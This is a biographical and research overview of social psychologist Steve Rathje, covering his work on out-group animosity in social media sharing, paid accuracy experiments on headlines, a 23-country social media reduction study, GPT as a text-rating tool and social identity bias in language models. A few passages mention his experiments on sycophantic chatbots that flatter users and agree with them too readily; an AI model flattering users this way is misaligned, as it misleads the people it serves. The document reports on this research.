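# Steve Rathje: career and research, from social media polarization to AI chatbots

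## Education, academic posts and collaborators

Steve Rathje is an American social psychologist who studies the psychology of technology. Across his work, he asks how group identity, political polarization and the spread of information interact with new technology. He first focused mostly on social media and has more recently studied AI chatbots as well. Rathje received his PhD from the University of Cambridge in 2022 and then became a postdoctoral fellow at New York University (NYU). Carnegie Mellon University has since appointed him assistant professor of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how design shapes that use.

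Rathje's research often refers to in-groups and out-groups. An in-group is a group a person identifies with, such as a party, a nation or the supporters of a football club, while an out-group is one they see as other. According to social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, people draw part of their self-image from their groups and therefore tend to favour them. This would help explain why someone enjoys and shares a post mocking the other party even when nothing practical is at stake.

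Affective polarization is dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties. It differs from disagreement over policy, since two voters can want nearly the same tax rate and still regard each other's party with contempt. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends it to deceive. Rathje often writes "(mis)information" when he covers both true and false news.

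A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and generate language. OpenAI's GPT models, which power the chatbot ChatGPT, are LLMs. Rathje has used LLMs to measure psychological content in text, helped examine them for group bias, and run experiments on how flattering chatbots affect users.

### Stanford: theatre, metaphor and framing

Rathje came to psychology through theatre, according to Facciani's podcast interview with him, *The Psychology of Virality in the Age of AI*. As a student at Stanford University, he wrote *Signs*, a surrealistic comedy that the Stanford Theater Lab produced in 2016. The play won him a $10,000 commission and a production from a theatre in Oregon, Stanford News (2018) reported. He also founded Proscenium Live, a free annual festival of new plays in Portland.

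Rathje later studied the effects of theatre, concluding in a 2021 paper with the psychologists Leor Hackel and Jamil Zaki that attending live performances improves empathy, changes attitudes and leads people to behave more helpfully towards others. The Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab, which he joined for his doctorate, lists the paper among his key publications. It differs somewhat from the rest of his work but shares its interest in what influences an audience.

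He earned his degree in psychology with honors and minored in symbolic systems, a Stanford programme that combines computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology. He worked on his honors thesis with Alia Crum and Carol Dweck, two Stanford psychologists known for research on mindsets, the basic beliefs people hold about themselves and the world. The thesis was a series of studies on how metaphorical language influences mindsets and beliefs.

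Metaphor is one form of framing, which means presenting the same matter in different words or with a different emphasis. Rathje had already written a 2017 *Guardian* article on how framing works in political argument and how people might use that knowledge to talk to each other better. In his scholarship application, he proposed to continue studying framing at Cambridge. Stanford News reported that his longer-term plan was to become a psychology professor and a public communicator of psychology.

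### Cambridge: the doctorate on misinformation

Rathje was one of 35 Americans to win a Gates Cambridge Scholarship in 2018, and he went to Trinity College, Cambridge, that year. The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation established the scholarships in 2000 for graduate students from outside the United Kingdom.

Rathje's doctoral thesis differed somewhat from his proposal. It is titled *Accuracy and Social Motivations Shape Judgements of (Mis)Information* and is dated 28 August 2022 in Cambridge's thesis record. The record lists only one advisor, Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist who directs the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab.

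Psychologists disagree about why people believe and share false news, and in his thesis Rathje tries to reconcile the two main camps. Some researchers emphasize identity, arguing that people are motivated to accept and share whatever suits their side. Others leave motive out and point to gaps in knowledge, a failure to reflect, or inattention to whether a story is true. Rathje argues that people are motivated both to be accurate and to stand with their group, and that these motives often conflict. Personality and the information a person happens to see also matter.

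He tested this by analyzing millions of social media posts, running online experiments, linking people's survey answers to their Twitter accounts, and conducting a field experiment that gave people incentives to follow or unfollow particular accounts. Combining these methods suited the question, because records of real posts show what people do on a platform but reveal little about why, while an online experiment can isolate a motive only by taking people out of their ordinary surroundings.

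The project won a dissertation award in 2021, before it was finished, under the slightly different title "Accuracy and Social Incentives Shape Belief in (Mis)information", according to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Past Dissertation Award Winners*. The year after the degree, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, under the title of the thesis, the project's experiments on paying people to judge headlines correctly.

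### New York University and the 23-country experiment

Rathje moved from Cambridge to NYU's Social Identity and Morality Lab, according to *Dr Steve Rathje*, from his former lab, the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab. Social psychologist Jay Van Bavel runs the NYU lab. Rathje has held postdoctoral fellowships there from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research across the sciences, and from the research fund of the French insurer AXA.

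The AXA fellowship came from a 2024 call on misinformation and the loss of trust. The AXA Research Fund awarded eight early-career researchers up to €140,000 each. Rathje's project was an experiment on the effects of social media around the world.

Rathje's largest study tests the effects of social media around the world. Most research on these effects comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, and there are signs that they differ elsewhere. According to AXA Research Fund's *Testing the causal impact of social media around the globe*, the plan was to recruit more than 8,000 participants in 23 countries, with over 200 researchers taking part. Participants receive an incentive to cut their social media screen time for two weeks. The researchers then look for changes in participants' knowledge of the news, exposure to online hostility, feelings about other groups, and general well-being.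 They also test whether the effects vary with features of a country, such as income inequality or the strength of its democracy. They first ran pilot studies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil.

*Nature* has accepted the study in principle as a Registered Report, according to Rathje's guest biography from the podcast *On Wisdom*, on which he appeared in November 2025. In this format, a journal reviews the question and methods before the results are known, and commits to publishing the findings whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan. This removes much of the temptation to look for a striking result, but it doesn't address the limits of the study's design. Two weeks is a short time, and a person who cuts down still lives in a society where everyone else uses social media as before. A null result would therefore not show that the platforms have no effect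 on politics.

AXA and the biography both name Rathje as the study's leader, but Templeton World Charity Foundation's grant record, *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media on Polarization Around the Globe*, lists Van Bavel as director and Joshua Tucker, also of NYU, as co-director. The $249,999 grant covers September 2023 to August 2025. The two accounts probably do not conflict, since established professors often hold the grant for a project that a postdoctoral researcher runs from day to day.

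### The appointment at Carnegie Mellon

The Gates Cambridge scholarship programme's biography of Rathje describes the new post as an assistant professorship of human-computer interaction in the School of Computer Science, starting in autumn 2026. It comes with a joint appointment "by courtesy" in the Department of Social and Decision Sciences, meaning an affiliation with a second department that normally involves few formal duties.

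Gates Cambridge still called Rathje "incoming" in July 2026. By early December 2026, no Carnegie Mellon directory page or announcement had turned up to show that he had started the post. He may well have started on schedule, but the public evidence confirms only the appointment and its planned start date.

The move takes a psychologist into a school of computer science, where research on chatbots and their users is already under way. In Lindahl (2026), *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, the university describes a team there, including Hong Shen and Jodi Forlizzi of its Human-Computer Interaction Institute, that is trying to detect when a person's attachment to a chatbot is becoming unhealthy. The team reads court documents from cases of alleged harm and is exploring simulated conversations between chatbots and artificial users. Rathje does not appear in the article. Still,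 the subject lies close to his own experiments on chatbots that agree with their users too readily. (The school has also changed its name, and is now the Kenneth C. Griffin School of Computer Science.)

### Main collaborators

Van der Linden studies how people process false information, how it spreads through online networks, and how to "prebunk" it, according to Prosocial World's *Sander van der Linden*. Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they encounter it, by analogy with a vaccine. Rathje took part in this work as well as in the studies of belief and sharing that make up his thesis. The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'Steve Rathje'* includes an August 2022 article on how to "inoculate" millions of social media users against misinformation.

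Jon Roozenbeek was a colleague and co-author of Rathje's. Nothing in the thesis record indicates that he was Rathje's supervisor. He directs the Influence and Technology Lab and is an affiliated lecturer at Cambridge and an associate professor at VU University in Amsterdam, according to the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Academic staff*. With Rathje, van der Linden and others, he wrote a 2021 paper on the language that conspiracy theorists and their followers use on Twitter, and he was second author of the 2023 paper on judging headlines.

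Van Bavel approaches the same problems through the study of group conflict. According to New York University's job notice *Postdoctoral Associate (Civic Science Fellowship) (Van Bavel Lab)*, his lab there is attached to the Center for Conflict and Cooperation, whose researchers study polarization and discrimination between groups and how these relate to misinformation, democracy, AI and social media. He has also held a $172,846 grant to identify which social media platforms are associated with polarization and to test ways of reducing it, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Understanding How Online Social Networks Contribute to Polarization*.

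Van Bavel began working with Rathje before the NYU fellowship. In 2021, while Rathje was still a doctoral student, they and four others, including Tucker, published a model of why people believe and share political news. Van Bavel also co-authored the 2023 headline experiments. In 2025 he and Rathje wrote "The psychology of virality", a review of why some content spreads so fast, which Rathje discussed on the Stanford Psychology Podcast. Of the three senior colleagues' work with Rathje, Van Bavel's most clearly spans both social media and chatbots.

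Rathje and Van Bavel worked with a newer group on the chatbot experiments. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* lists the other team members as Meryl Ye, Laura K. Globig, Raunak M. Pillai and Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello. Ye, the second author, studies how users behave and how information moves in online social networks. Ye began a PhD in Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science in August 2024, so Rathje already had a co-author there before his own planned start at the school.

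### Awards, grants and public communication

In February 2024 the Association for Psychological Science named Rathje and Roozenbeek "Rising Stars", a title for members in the first years after the PhD (Wanitzek, 2024). (On Wisdom credits the American Psychological Association instead, apparently by mistake.) *Forbes* put Rathje on its "30 Under 30" list for 2025. His thesis was also a finalist for an award labelled "SESP", the initials of the Society of Experimental Social Psychology.

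Other figures come from biographies of the kind academics usually supply themselves. The Gates Cambridge biography lists 37 academic papers and the On Wisdom one lists 39, though they may just have been written at different times. Both put his grant funding at more than $2.7 million. On Wisdom attributes $1.7 million to the 23-country experiment, so if the total includes that money, one collaborative project accounts for more than 60% of it. The total probably reflects the size of the projects he has worked on rather than money he alone controlled.

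As a student, Rathje said he also planned to be a public communicator, and he has done this alongside his research. After the *Guardian* article on framing, he wrote in 2018 for *Quartz* about how metaphors change opinions and for *Psychology Today* about why people ignore facts. Gates Cambridge says his writing has also appeared in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *LA Times* and the *Boston Globe*. He also makes short psychology videos on TikTok as @stevepsychology, where he has more than a million followers, according to Gates Cambridge.

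## Why divisive posts spread and why people believe false news

Social media companies earn money from attention, so they have a reason to promote posts that attract clicks, comments and shares. Rathje argues that in politics this rewards hostility. People want to look like good members of their group, and when two parties dislike each other intensely, sharing an attack on the other side is an easy way to do that. The platform then shows the attack to more people, which gives politicians and news outlets a reason to write more attacks. Group loyalty also competes with accuracy when people judge news, as Rathje argued in his thesis, and the prospect of likes and shares gives loyalty more influence. If this is right, platforms could reduce hostility and false belief by changing what they reward, even if nobody changed party.

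The argument has several steps, and Rathje has better evidence for some than for others.

### Counting out-group words on Facebook and Twitter

The main evidence that hostility spreads comes from *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), in which Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden analyzed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts, mostly from 2016 to 2020. About 827,000 came from liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, and conservative ones, such as Fox News, and about 1.9 million came from members of Congress.

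To find out-group language, they counted words from fixed lists, an approach called a dictionary method. The lists contained the 100 most famous politicians of each party, all the Democrats and Republicans in Congress, and about ten identity terms for each side, such as "leftist" or "conservative". A Republican name counted as an out-group word in a Democrat's post and as an in-group word in a Republican's. They used other lists to find positive words, negative words and "moral-emotional" words, which express both a moral judgement and a feeling.

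The researchers then estimated how the number of shares changed with each extra word of a given type, controlling for the account's follower count and whether the post had a link, photo or video. Because a few posts get a huge number of shares, they used the logarithm of the count, which makes the results multipliers. Across all the data, each additional out-group word multiplied the predicted number of shares by 1.67, a 67% increase. A post that would otherwise get 100 shares would get about 167 with one such word and about 279 with two. Rathje and colleagues call this a rise in the "odds" of a share, but their model predicts the number of shares, not the odds.

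Emotional language mattered much less than out-group words. Each negative word raised predicted shares by 14% and each moral-emotional word by 10%, while each positive word lowered them by 5%. In-group words made no reliable difference overall. The out-group effect was stronger for members of Congress (99% per word) than for news outlets (41%), but it did not differ reliably between left and right or between the two platforms.

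The word "drives" in the title is stronger than the evidence supports, and the researchers partly concede this by calling their results correlational. Politicians probably name their opponents most when something important has happened, and people may share those posts because of the event. The model controls for an account's number of followers but not for the importance of the news. The researchers also couldn't see who shared the posts or how the platforms' algorithms had ranked them.

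A word list also can't distinguish an attack from a mention. One of the most popular posts from liberal outlets was a breaking-news alert that Trump had been impeached, which people shared 82,886 times. It contains no insult, yet the method counts it as out-group language. Rathje and colleagues' answer is to look at Facebook's reaction buttons. Each out-group word more than doubled the predicted number of "angry" reactions, whereas in-group words went with "love". They also checked that the result didn't depend on Trump or any other famous name, and found that general identity terms alone raised predicted shares by 91% per word. This makes animosity a reasonable reading of the overall pattern, though an angry reader may be angry about the event rather than at the other party. (Rathje has since tested GPT as a replacement for word lists.)

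### When solidarity spreads further than hostility

The 2021 data came from one country in an unusually bitter period. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* (Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 1.6 million posts from Ukrainian news pages. This challenge came partly from Rathje's own collaborators, van der Linden and Roozenbeek, who co-authored the paper.

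Before the full-scale invasion, the American result mostly held. Out-group mentions were the strongest predictor of engagement in three of the four datasets, although each word added only 4% to 23% to engagement. After the invasion, the effect of naming Russia on pro-Ukrainian pages fell from 16% to 7% per word on Facebook and from 23% to 6% on Twitter. Posts expressing solidarity with Ukrainians were now more strongly linked to engagement than posts expressing hostility to Russians.

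A threat milder than an invasion can apparently have a similar effect. In *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) studied 62,118 American Facebook posts from July 2024, when a gunman shot Donald Trump and, eight days later, Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify whether each post expressed hostility or solidarity, which avoids some of the problems with word lists.

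Before the shooting, hostile posts from conservative accounts got 43% more engagement than other posts, and posts expressing solidarity got 36% more. In the eight days from the shooting, the figures were 20% for hostility and 53% for solidarity. After Biden withdrew, hostile posts again had the larger advantage. On liberal accounts, the advantage for solidarity rose from 20% before the shooting to 91% after Biden's withdrawal. Hostile posts on those accounts still got 79% more engagement after his withdrawal, and the margins of error for the 91% and 79% figures overlap.

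Both studies therefore limit the 2021 claim but do not overturn it. Marks and colleagues found that hostility is usually the stronger predictor in the United States. In their 2025 review, *The Psychology of Virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel accept this limit, citing the Ukrainian results and a Spanish study in which affection for one's own party spread more efficiently on Twitter than hatred of its rivals. They suggest that the American pattern may partly reflect the country's particularly high political hostility, and that an outside threat can change what spreads.

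### Whether people want what they share

Hostile posts may do well simply because people like them. Economists often trust "revealed preferences", meaning what people choose, more than what people say they want. Facebook has similarly argued that its news feed ranking shows people what they "want to see".

Rathje and Van Bavel argue that widely shared content is often not widely liked, which they call the "paradox of virality". They cite a survey by Rathje and others in which 511 Americans said that divisive content spreads widely on social media but shouldn't, and that they wanted accurate, positive and nuanced posts to spread instead. One explanation is weak self-control. About 70% of smokers say they would like to quit, so their smoking is poor evidence of what they want. Similarly, people may look at hostile posts much as they look at a car crash.

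Another explanation is that a minority of users does most of the sharing. By one estimate, about 0.1% of Twitter users share about 80% of its misinformation. Most people disapprove of divisive tweets, but the few who often interact with politicians approve of them. If this explanation is right, a large number of shares reflects the preferences of a small and unusual group.

Surveys are weak evidence of what people want to see on social media, since people may say they want accurate and nuanced posts because that is the respectable answer. A better test is to change their feeds and see whether they lose interest. Rathje and others did this in two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, described in the preprint (a paper made public before journal review) *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*. They gave Twitter users an incentive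 to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers. Those users became more satisfied with their feeds and engaged with more accurate news, and their engagement did not fall.

Brady, Finkel and colleagues (2026) altered the feeds of people on Bluesky, a rival to X, for eight weeks in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. One of the researchers suggests in MediaCat's *Taking the megaphone away from social-media loudmouths* that the trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping engagement "may be overstated". Both experiments support Rathje's view that platforms could show people less hostility without driving them away.

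### Whether a hostile feed changes its readers

The 2021 study could show what people share but not how the posts affect readers. The unfollowing experiments offer some evidence of those effects. Participants' feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the improvement lasted at least six months.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to find antidemocratic or hostile partisan posts in the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign, and made these posts more or less prominent for ten days. Feelings about the other party shifted by a little over two points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between the parties. The change was small, but the experiment was short and left most of the feed alone. The two-point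 shift can't be compared directly with the 23.5%, which is a relative figure.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinion in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no political effect from switching the algorithm off, so the result may depend on the platform and the period.

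People seldom unfollow accounts unprompted, which limits unfollowing as a remedy. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak tracked about 900,000 followers of accounts that spread health misinformation on Twitter in *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders*. Only 0.52% of those follower ties ended each month. The accounts weren't the partisan influencers in Rathje's experiments, but the figure suggests that any large effect would require a platform to prompt its users or change their feeds for them.

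### Paying people to judge headlines correctly

People more readily believe news that suits their party. They may want it to be true, or they may know different things, since Democrats and Republicans follow different news sources. In *Accuracy and Social Motivations Shape Judgements of (Mis)Information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek, Van Bavel and van der Linden tried to separate these explanations by paying people for correct answers. If partisans differ only in what they know, paying them shouldn't change their judgements.

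The four experiments had 3,364 American participants in total. Each participant judged 16 headlines. Half of the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. One false headline claimed that the White House chef had quit because Trump ate only fast food. Participants in the paid group could earn 50 cents for 13 correct answers or a dollar for 15.

In the first experiment, paid participants got an average of 11.01 headlines right, compared with 10.43 for unpaid participants. Partisan bias, measured as the number of headlines people accepted from their own side minus the number from the other, was 31% lower among paid participants. Most of the difference came from true headlines that favoured the other party, of which paid participants accepted 52% and unpaid participants 38%.

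Paying participants had no reliable effect on their belief in false headlines in this experiment or in the combined data. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people reject true news for partisan reasons, but much weaker evidence that they accept false news for partisan reasons.

A second experiment tested the social motive more directly. The researchers paid some participants to predict which headlines their own party would like, a task meant to resemble posting for likes. These participants became more willing to share news that suited their side, whether true or false. They were also slightly worse than unpaid participants at telling true from false, though that difference could be due to chance. Participants paid both for accuracy and for predicting their party's likes did worse than those paid only for accuracy, which is clearer evidence that the social motive reduces accuracy.

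In the experiments, unpaid conservatives got 9.26 headlines right and unpaid liberals got 10.93. Paid conservatives got 10.12, which narrowed the gap with unpaid liberals by 52%. Payment helped liberals too, so the gap would have narrowed by less if both groups had been paid.

Participants who wanted the money may also have just guessed what fact-checkers would say. To test this, the researchers replaced the payment in one group with a short text on the value of accuracy and a promise of feedback. These participants accepted 44% of true headlines favouring the other party, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% in the paid group. Few participants in the experiments admitted to answering against their real beliefs for money. These results are some evidence against guessing, but the text did not reliably improve accuracy overall, and a promise of feedback might encourage people to guess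 the official answer.

A rival account puts more weight on attention. According to *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, when people judge whether a headline is true, its truth predicts their answers far better than their party does. Party matters more when they decide what to share. On this view, people share falsehoods largely because they aren't thinking about accuracy at that moment.

The choice of headlines may explain some of the disagreement. Rathje and his co-authors deliberately picked headlines that Democrats and Republicans had rated differently in an earlier test, so party affiliation could have a larger effect.

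Paying people did little to help them recognize false headlines, so they may need other help. Rathje, Roozenbeek and van der Linden have tried to provide it through "inoculation." In a 2022 paper in *Science Advances*, they and their co-authors reported that short videos about common manipulation techniques improved people's resistance to misinformation on social media. Rathje and Van Bavel find the underlying comparison of misinformation to a virus useful but imperfect, because people often spread information on purpose, and they interpret or ignore what they read.

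### Cutting down on social media in 23 countries

Rathje's 23-country experiment tests more broadly what happens when people spend less time on social media overall. In December 2025, *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Usage Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) reported no main results. The researchers planned to collect the data throughout 2026, after which *Nature* would review the paper again. They withheld the results of their pilot studies, which had 894 participants, so that academics and members of the public could predict the main findings first.

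One difficulty will be getting people to cut down on social media. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes experiments that asked young adults to stay under 30 minutes a day. Of the 346 people with this limit who provided later data, only 10% kept to it for a week. In another study, with a 60-minute limit and daily reminders, more than half never met the target on any day. Well-being did not improve, but too few people complied for the studies to establish the effect of cutting down. Rathje's team is offering an incentive, which may help.

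The answer may also differ between countries, which is why Rathje's team is testing so many. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility*, surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries and found more online hostility in countries with less equal incomes and weaker democracy. This suggests that online hostility depends on the society as well as on platform design, although a survey can't establish which conditions cause it.

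## Language models as a research tool and as a source of group bias

Comparing online hostility across countries requires a measure that works in many languages. The word lists in Rathje's 2021 study suited only American politics. A researcher can instead show an LLM a post in almost any language and ask how angry or offensive the post is.

Rathje's papers suggest that this practical need led him to AI. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) list his 2021 paper among the many that used dictionary methods, and argue that these methods are often inaccurate because they ignore context. The team ran its first tests in April 2023, months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

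Rathje probably also came to this research through his Cambridge connections. Hu and Kyrychenko (2024), in *Are AI models as divided as we are?*, trace their study of group bias to 2022, when they began their doctorates at Cambridge. That year Russia invaded Ukraine and OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and they wondered whether AI systems shared the human tendency to divide the world into "us" and "them". Rathje became one of their co-authors.

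### Asking GPT to rate a text

To test GPT, Rathje and his co-authors gathered 47,925 tweets, news headlines and Reddit comments that people had already rated. The texts were in 12 languages, eight of them African. Some raters had judged sentiment (positive, neutral or negative), while others had looked for particular emotions, offensive language or moral values. The paper usually gives the number of datasets as 15, but its table lists 16, including a set of Reddit comments about morality.

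The prompts were short and gave GPT no examples to learn from. For sentiment, the researchers asked, "Is the sentiment of this text positive, neutral, or negative?" and told GPT to answer only with a number. They compared its answers with the human ratings, which they treated as correct.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of GPT's answers that match the human ones. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. If 90 out of 100 tweets are positive, a program that calls every tweet positive is 90% accurate but never finds a negative one.

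The researchers therefore also used F1, which combines precision and recall. For negative tweets, precision is the share of the tweets labelled negative that really are negative. Recall is the share of the really negative tweets that the program finds. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The researchers generally calculated it for each label and averaged the scores. The program that calls everything positive would score about 0.95 for positive tweets and 0 for negative ones, so its average would be 0.47.

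GPT-4 was at least 89.9% accurate on each of six moral values in the Reddit comments, mostly because few comments expressed any given value and GPT-4 correctly labeled the rest as not expressing it. But its F1 was only 0.19 for purity and 0.17 for proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve.

### Better than word lists, worse than specialised models

GPT came much closer to human judgement than word lists did. People had rated 213 headlines from 1 to 7 for sentiment and four emotions. GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.69 with theirs, compared with 0.28 for the word lists. The comparison is a little unfair to one of the lists, which Rathje and colleagues note was not necessarily designed to reproduce other people's ratings.

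This also affects how to interpret the 2021 study, in which emotional words had much weaker effects than out-group words. A noisy measure usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, so emotion may matter more than that study suggested. The out-group result is more reliable, since a politician's name is easier to detect than a feeling.

GPT did less well against specialised models, which other researchers had trained on thousands of rated examples. Across 14 comparisons, the best version of GPT had an average F1 of 0.665, while the best specialised models averaged 0.735. GPT scored higher in only three comparisons, which were for sentiment in English, Arabic and Amharic, and the specialised models for English and Arabic dated from 2017. GPT's lowest F1 scores were 0.448 in Tsonga and 0.505 in Twi, where the specialised models scored 0.607 and 0.675.

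Even the 0.665 is a slightly high estimate, because it uses whichever version of GPT did best on each dataset, and a researcher with no rated examples couldn't know in advance which version to choose. On English sentiment, for example, the oldest of the three versions scored highest, partly because the newer ones more often labeled neutral tweets as positive or negative.

GPT's main advantage is convenience. A specialised model takes time and programming skill to build, and it may not work well on other material. One trained on tweets did worse than GPT on several of the moral values in the Reddit comments. GPT is therefore most attractive where nobody has built a specialised model. This is often the case for languages with little text online, but GPT's results in Tsonga suggest that it can be weak in those languages.

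### Repeat runs, leaked answers and human raters

GPT can give different answers to the same question, even at the setting that makes its output most predictable. The researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo, the newest version they tested, on the African tweets twice, one day apart. Agreement between the runs was 0.93 to 0.99 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when the ratings are identical. Translating the prompt for the Indonesian tweets into Indonesian also made little difference to the results.

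A day is a short gap, and Rathje and his co-authors acknowledge that other work found lower agreement over several months. They reply that human raters are usually far less consistent. That is a reasonable answer about random variation, but if a company withdraws a model, nobody can rerun the analysis, whereas a word list from 2015 will still give the same counts. McLoughlin, Matias and colleagues make the broader complaint in a 2026 *Nature Reviews Psychology* article, *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*.

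GPT's training data may also have included the test answers, since several of the datasets and their ratings had been online for years. The researchers reply that ten of the datasets were not publicly available when GPT was in training in 2021. That reduces the concern for the two older versions, but GPT-4 Turbo's training data ran to December 2023, and the African tweets were released earlier that year. Average F1 in the African languages rose from 0.520 with GPT-4 to 0.600 with GPT-4 Turbo, and leaked answers might explain some of that gain. The headline ratings were less likely to have leaked because they were available only on request, and GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse than GPT-4 on the headlines.

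The human ratings are an imperfect standard. Raters often disagreed, and a single person rated most of the Turkish tweets. The researchers also lacked detailed information about the raters, so they couldn't check whether GPT agreed more with some kinds of people than others. Critics point to evidence that GPT answers psychological tasks much as people in rich Western countries do. Rathje and his co-authors accept the concern, but reply that GPT still matched native speakers' judgements well and could help social scientists study more of the world. They also concede that they tested only whether GPT can predict how readers label a text, not whether it can detect what the writer felt.

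Much newer models have replaced all three versions of GPT, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers have continued to use the method. Marks and colleagues relied on it in their study of the 2024 presidential campaign. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) applies it to the harder problem of scoring people's personalities from short pieces of writing, and encourages psychologists to use LLMs more widely.

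*Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* adds further conditions, finding that LLMs can label psychological content validly if researchers check that the labels mean what they should and predict human ratings. The researchers developed their prompts on a third of each dataset and tested the final versions on the rest. This guards against choosing a prompt that happens to suit the data, a problem similar to choosing the best version of GPT for each dataset.

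### Completing "We are" and "They are"

A model that can recognise hostility between groups may also have learned some of that hostility from its training text. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) looked for such bias in 77 LLMs in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*.

According to the preprint (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023), Tiancheng Hu and Yara Kyrychenko conceived the study, collected and analysed the data, and led the writing. Rathje and the other three co-authors helped to develop the idea, gave feedback and assisted with the writing. However, Devitt's news article *AI Mirrors Human Bias* credits the paper to "Steve Rathje et al."

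The researchers gave each model the words "We are" or "They are" and let it finish the sentence. They discarded very short or repetitive results and continued until they had at least 1,000 usable sentences of each kind. This worked well for base models, which are trained only to predict text. Many chatbots are also trained to follow instructions and give answers people like, and these kept producing sentences such as "We are ready to tackle any challenge that comes our way." To get more variety from them, the researchers put a random sentence from the web before the prompt.

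A separate language model then labelled each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. For each LLM, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with other factors:

log odds of a positive sentence = α + β₁ × in-group + β₂ × word variety + β₃ × length

"In-group" is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence. Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Together with length, it roughly controls for writing quality. Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives an odds ratio: the odds that a "We are" sentence is positive divided by the odds that a "They are" sentence is positive. A ratio above 1 counts as in-group solidarity. A second regression compares the odds that a "They are" sentence is negative with the odds that a "We are" sentence is negative, and a ratio above 1 counts as out-group hostility.

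### What "93% more likely" means

Of the 77 models, 56 could complete the bare opening words. Pooling their sentences gave an odds ratio of 1.93 for solidarity and 2.15 for hostility. Hu and his co-authors describe the sentences as "93% more likely" to be positive and "115% more likely" to be negative, but these percentages are increases in odds.

Suppose that 40% of "They are" sentences are positive. The odds are then 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.93 gives odds of about 1.29 for "We are" sentences, or a probability of 1.29 / 2.29, about 56%. A rise from 40% to 56% is substantial, but it makes a positive sentence only about 41% more likely. Hu and Kyrychenko use the same loose wording in their article for general readers, describing base models as "about 70% more likely" to speak negatively about "them".

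The main pooled odds ratios from Hu and colleagues are:

| Source of the sentences | In-group solidarity | Out-group hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models completing the bare opening words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Human-written web text | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Small models before training on partisan tweets | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same models after that training | 4.61 | 6.50 |
| LLMs in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
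| Users in real conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

The human baseline comes from "We are" and "They are" sentences in four large collections of web text that developers often use to train LLMs. Solidarity did not differ significantly from the human average in 44 of the 56 models, and hostility did not in 42. These models may still differ from people, since a test on a few thousand sentences can miss a real difference. In the preprint, Hu and colleagues also report some large exceptions, including hostility ratios of 7.90 for one version of Meta's LLaMA and 8.42 for Google's Gemma.

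### Training on partisan tweets

If models learn this pattern from people, more partisan training text should strengthen it. The researchers further trained small models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, on tweets from American Republicans and Democrats. Both ratios rose sharply, and hostility rose more. A version of GPT-2 trained on Republican tweets wrote, "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." The paper describes the models as roughly five times more hostile after this training, although the pooled odds ratios differ by a factor of only about 3.6.

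They then trained the smallest GPT-2 on filtered versions of the tweets. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us" or half of the negative ones about "them" made little difference. Removing all of both kinds returned the model's bias to about its original levels or below, with almost no in-group solidarity left. Removing only the positive in-group sentences also reduced hostility towards the out-group, one of the researchers told Devitt.

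This experiment is good evidence that training text affects the result, because the researchers changed the text and kept the model the same. The filtering is less impressive as a remedy, because they removed sentences based on sentiment and then measured success by sentiment, so some improvement was almost certain. Filtering this way would also delete fair criticism of a group along with abuse, and the researchers acknowledge a tension between reducing bias and representing people's real views.

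### Whether the sentences show identity bias

Sentence sentiment is an indirect measure of group bias because "they" may refer to shoes or tax forms, and "we" on the web is often a company promoting itself. One of the study's examples of a negative sentence about the in-group is a polite apology to a customer that begins "We are also sorry".

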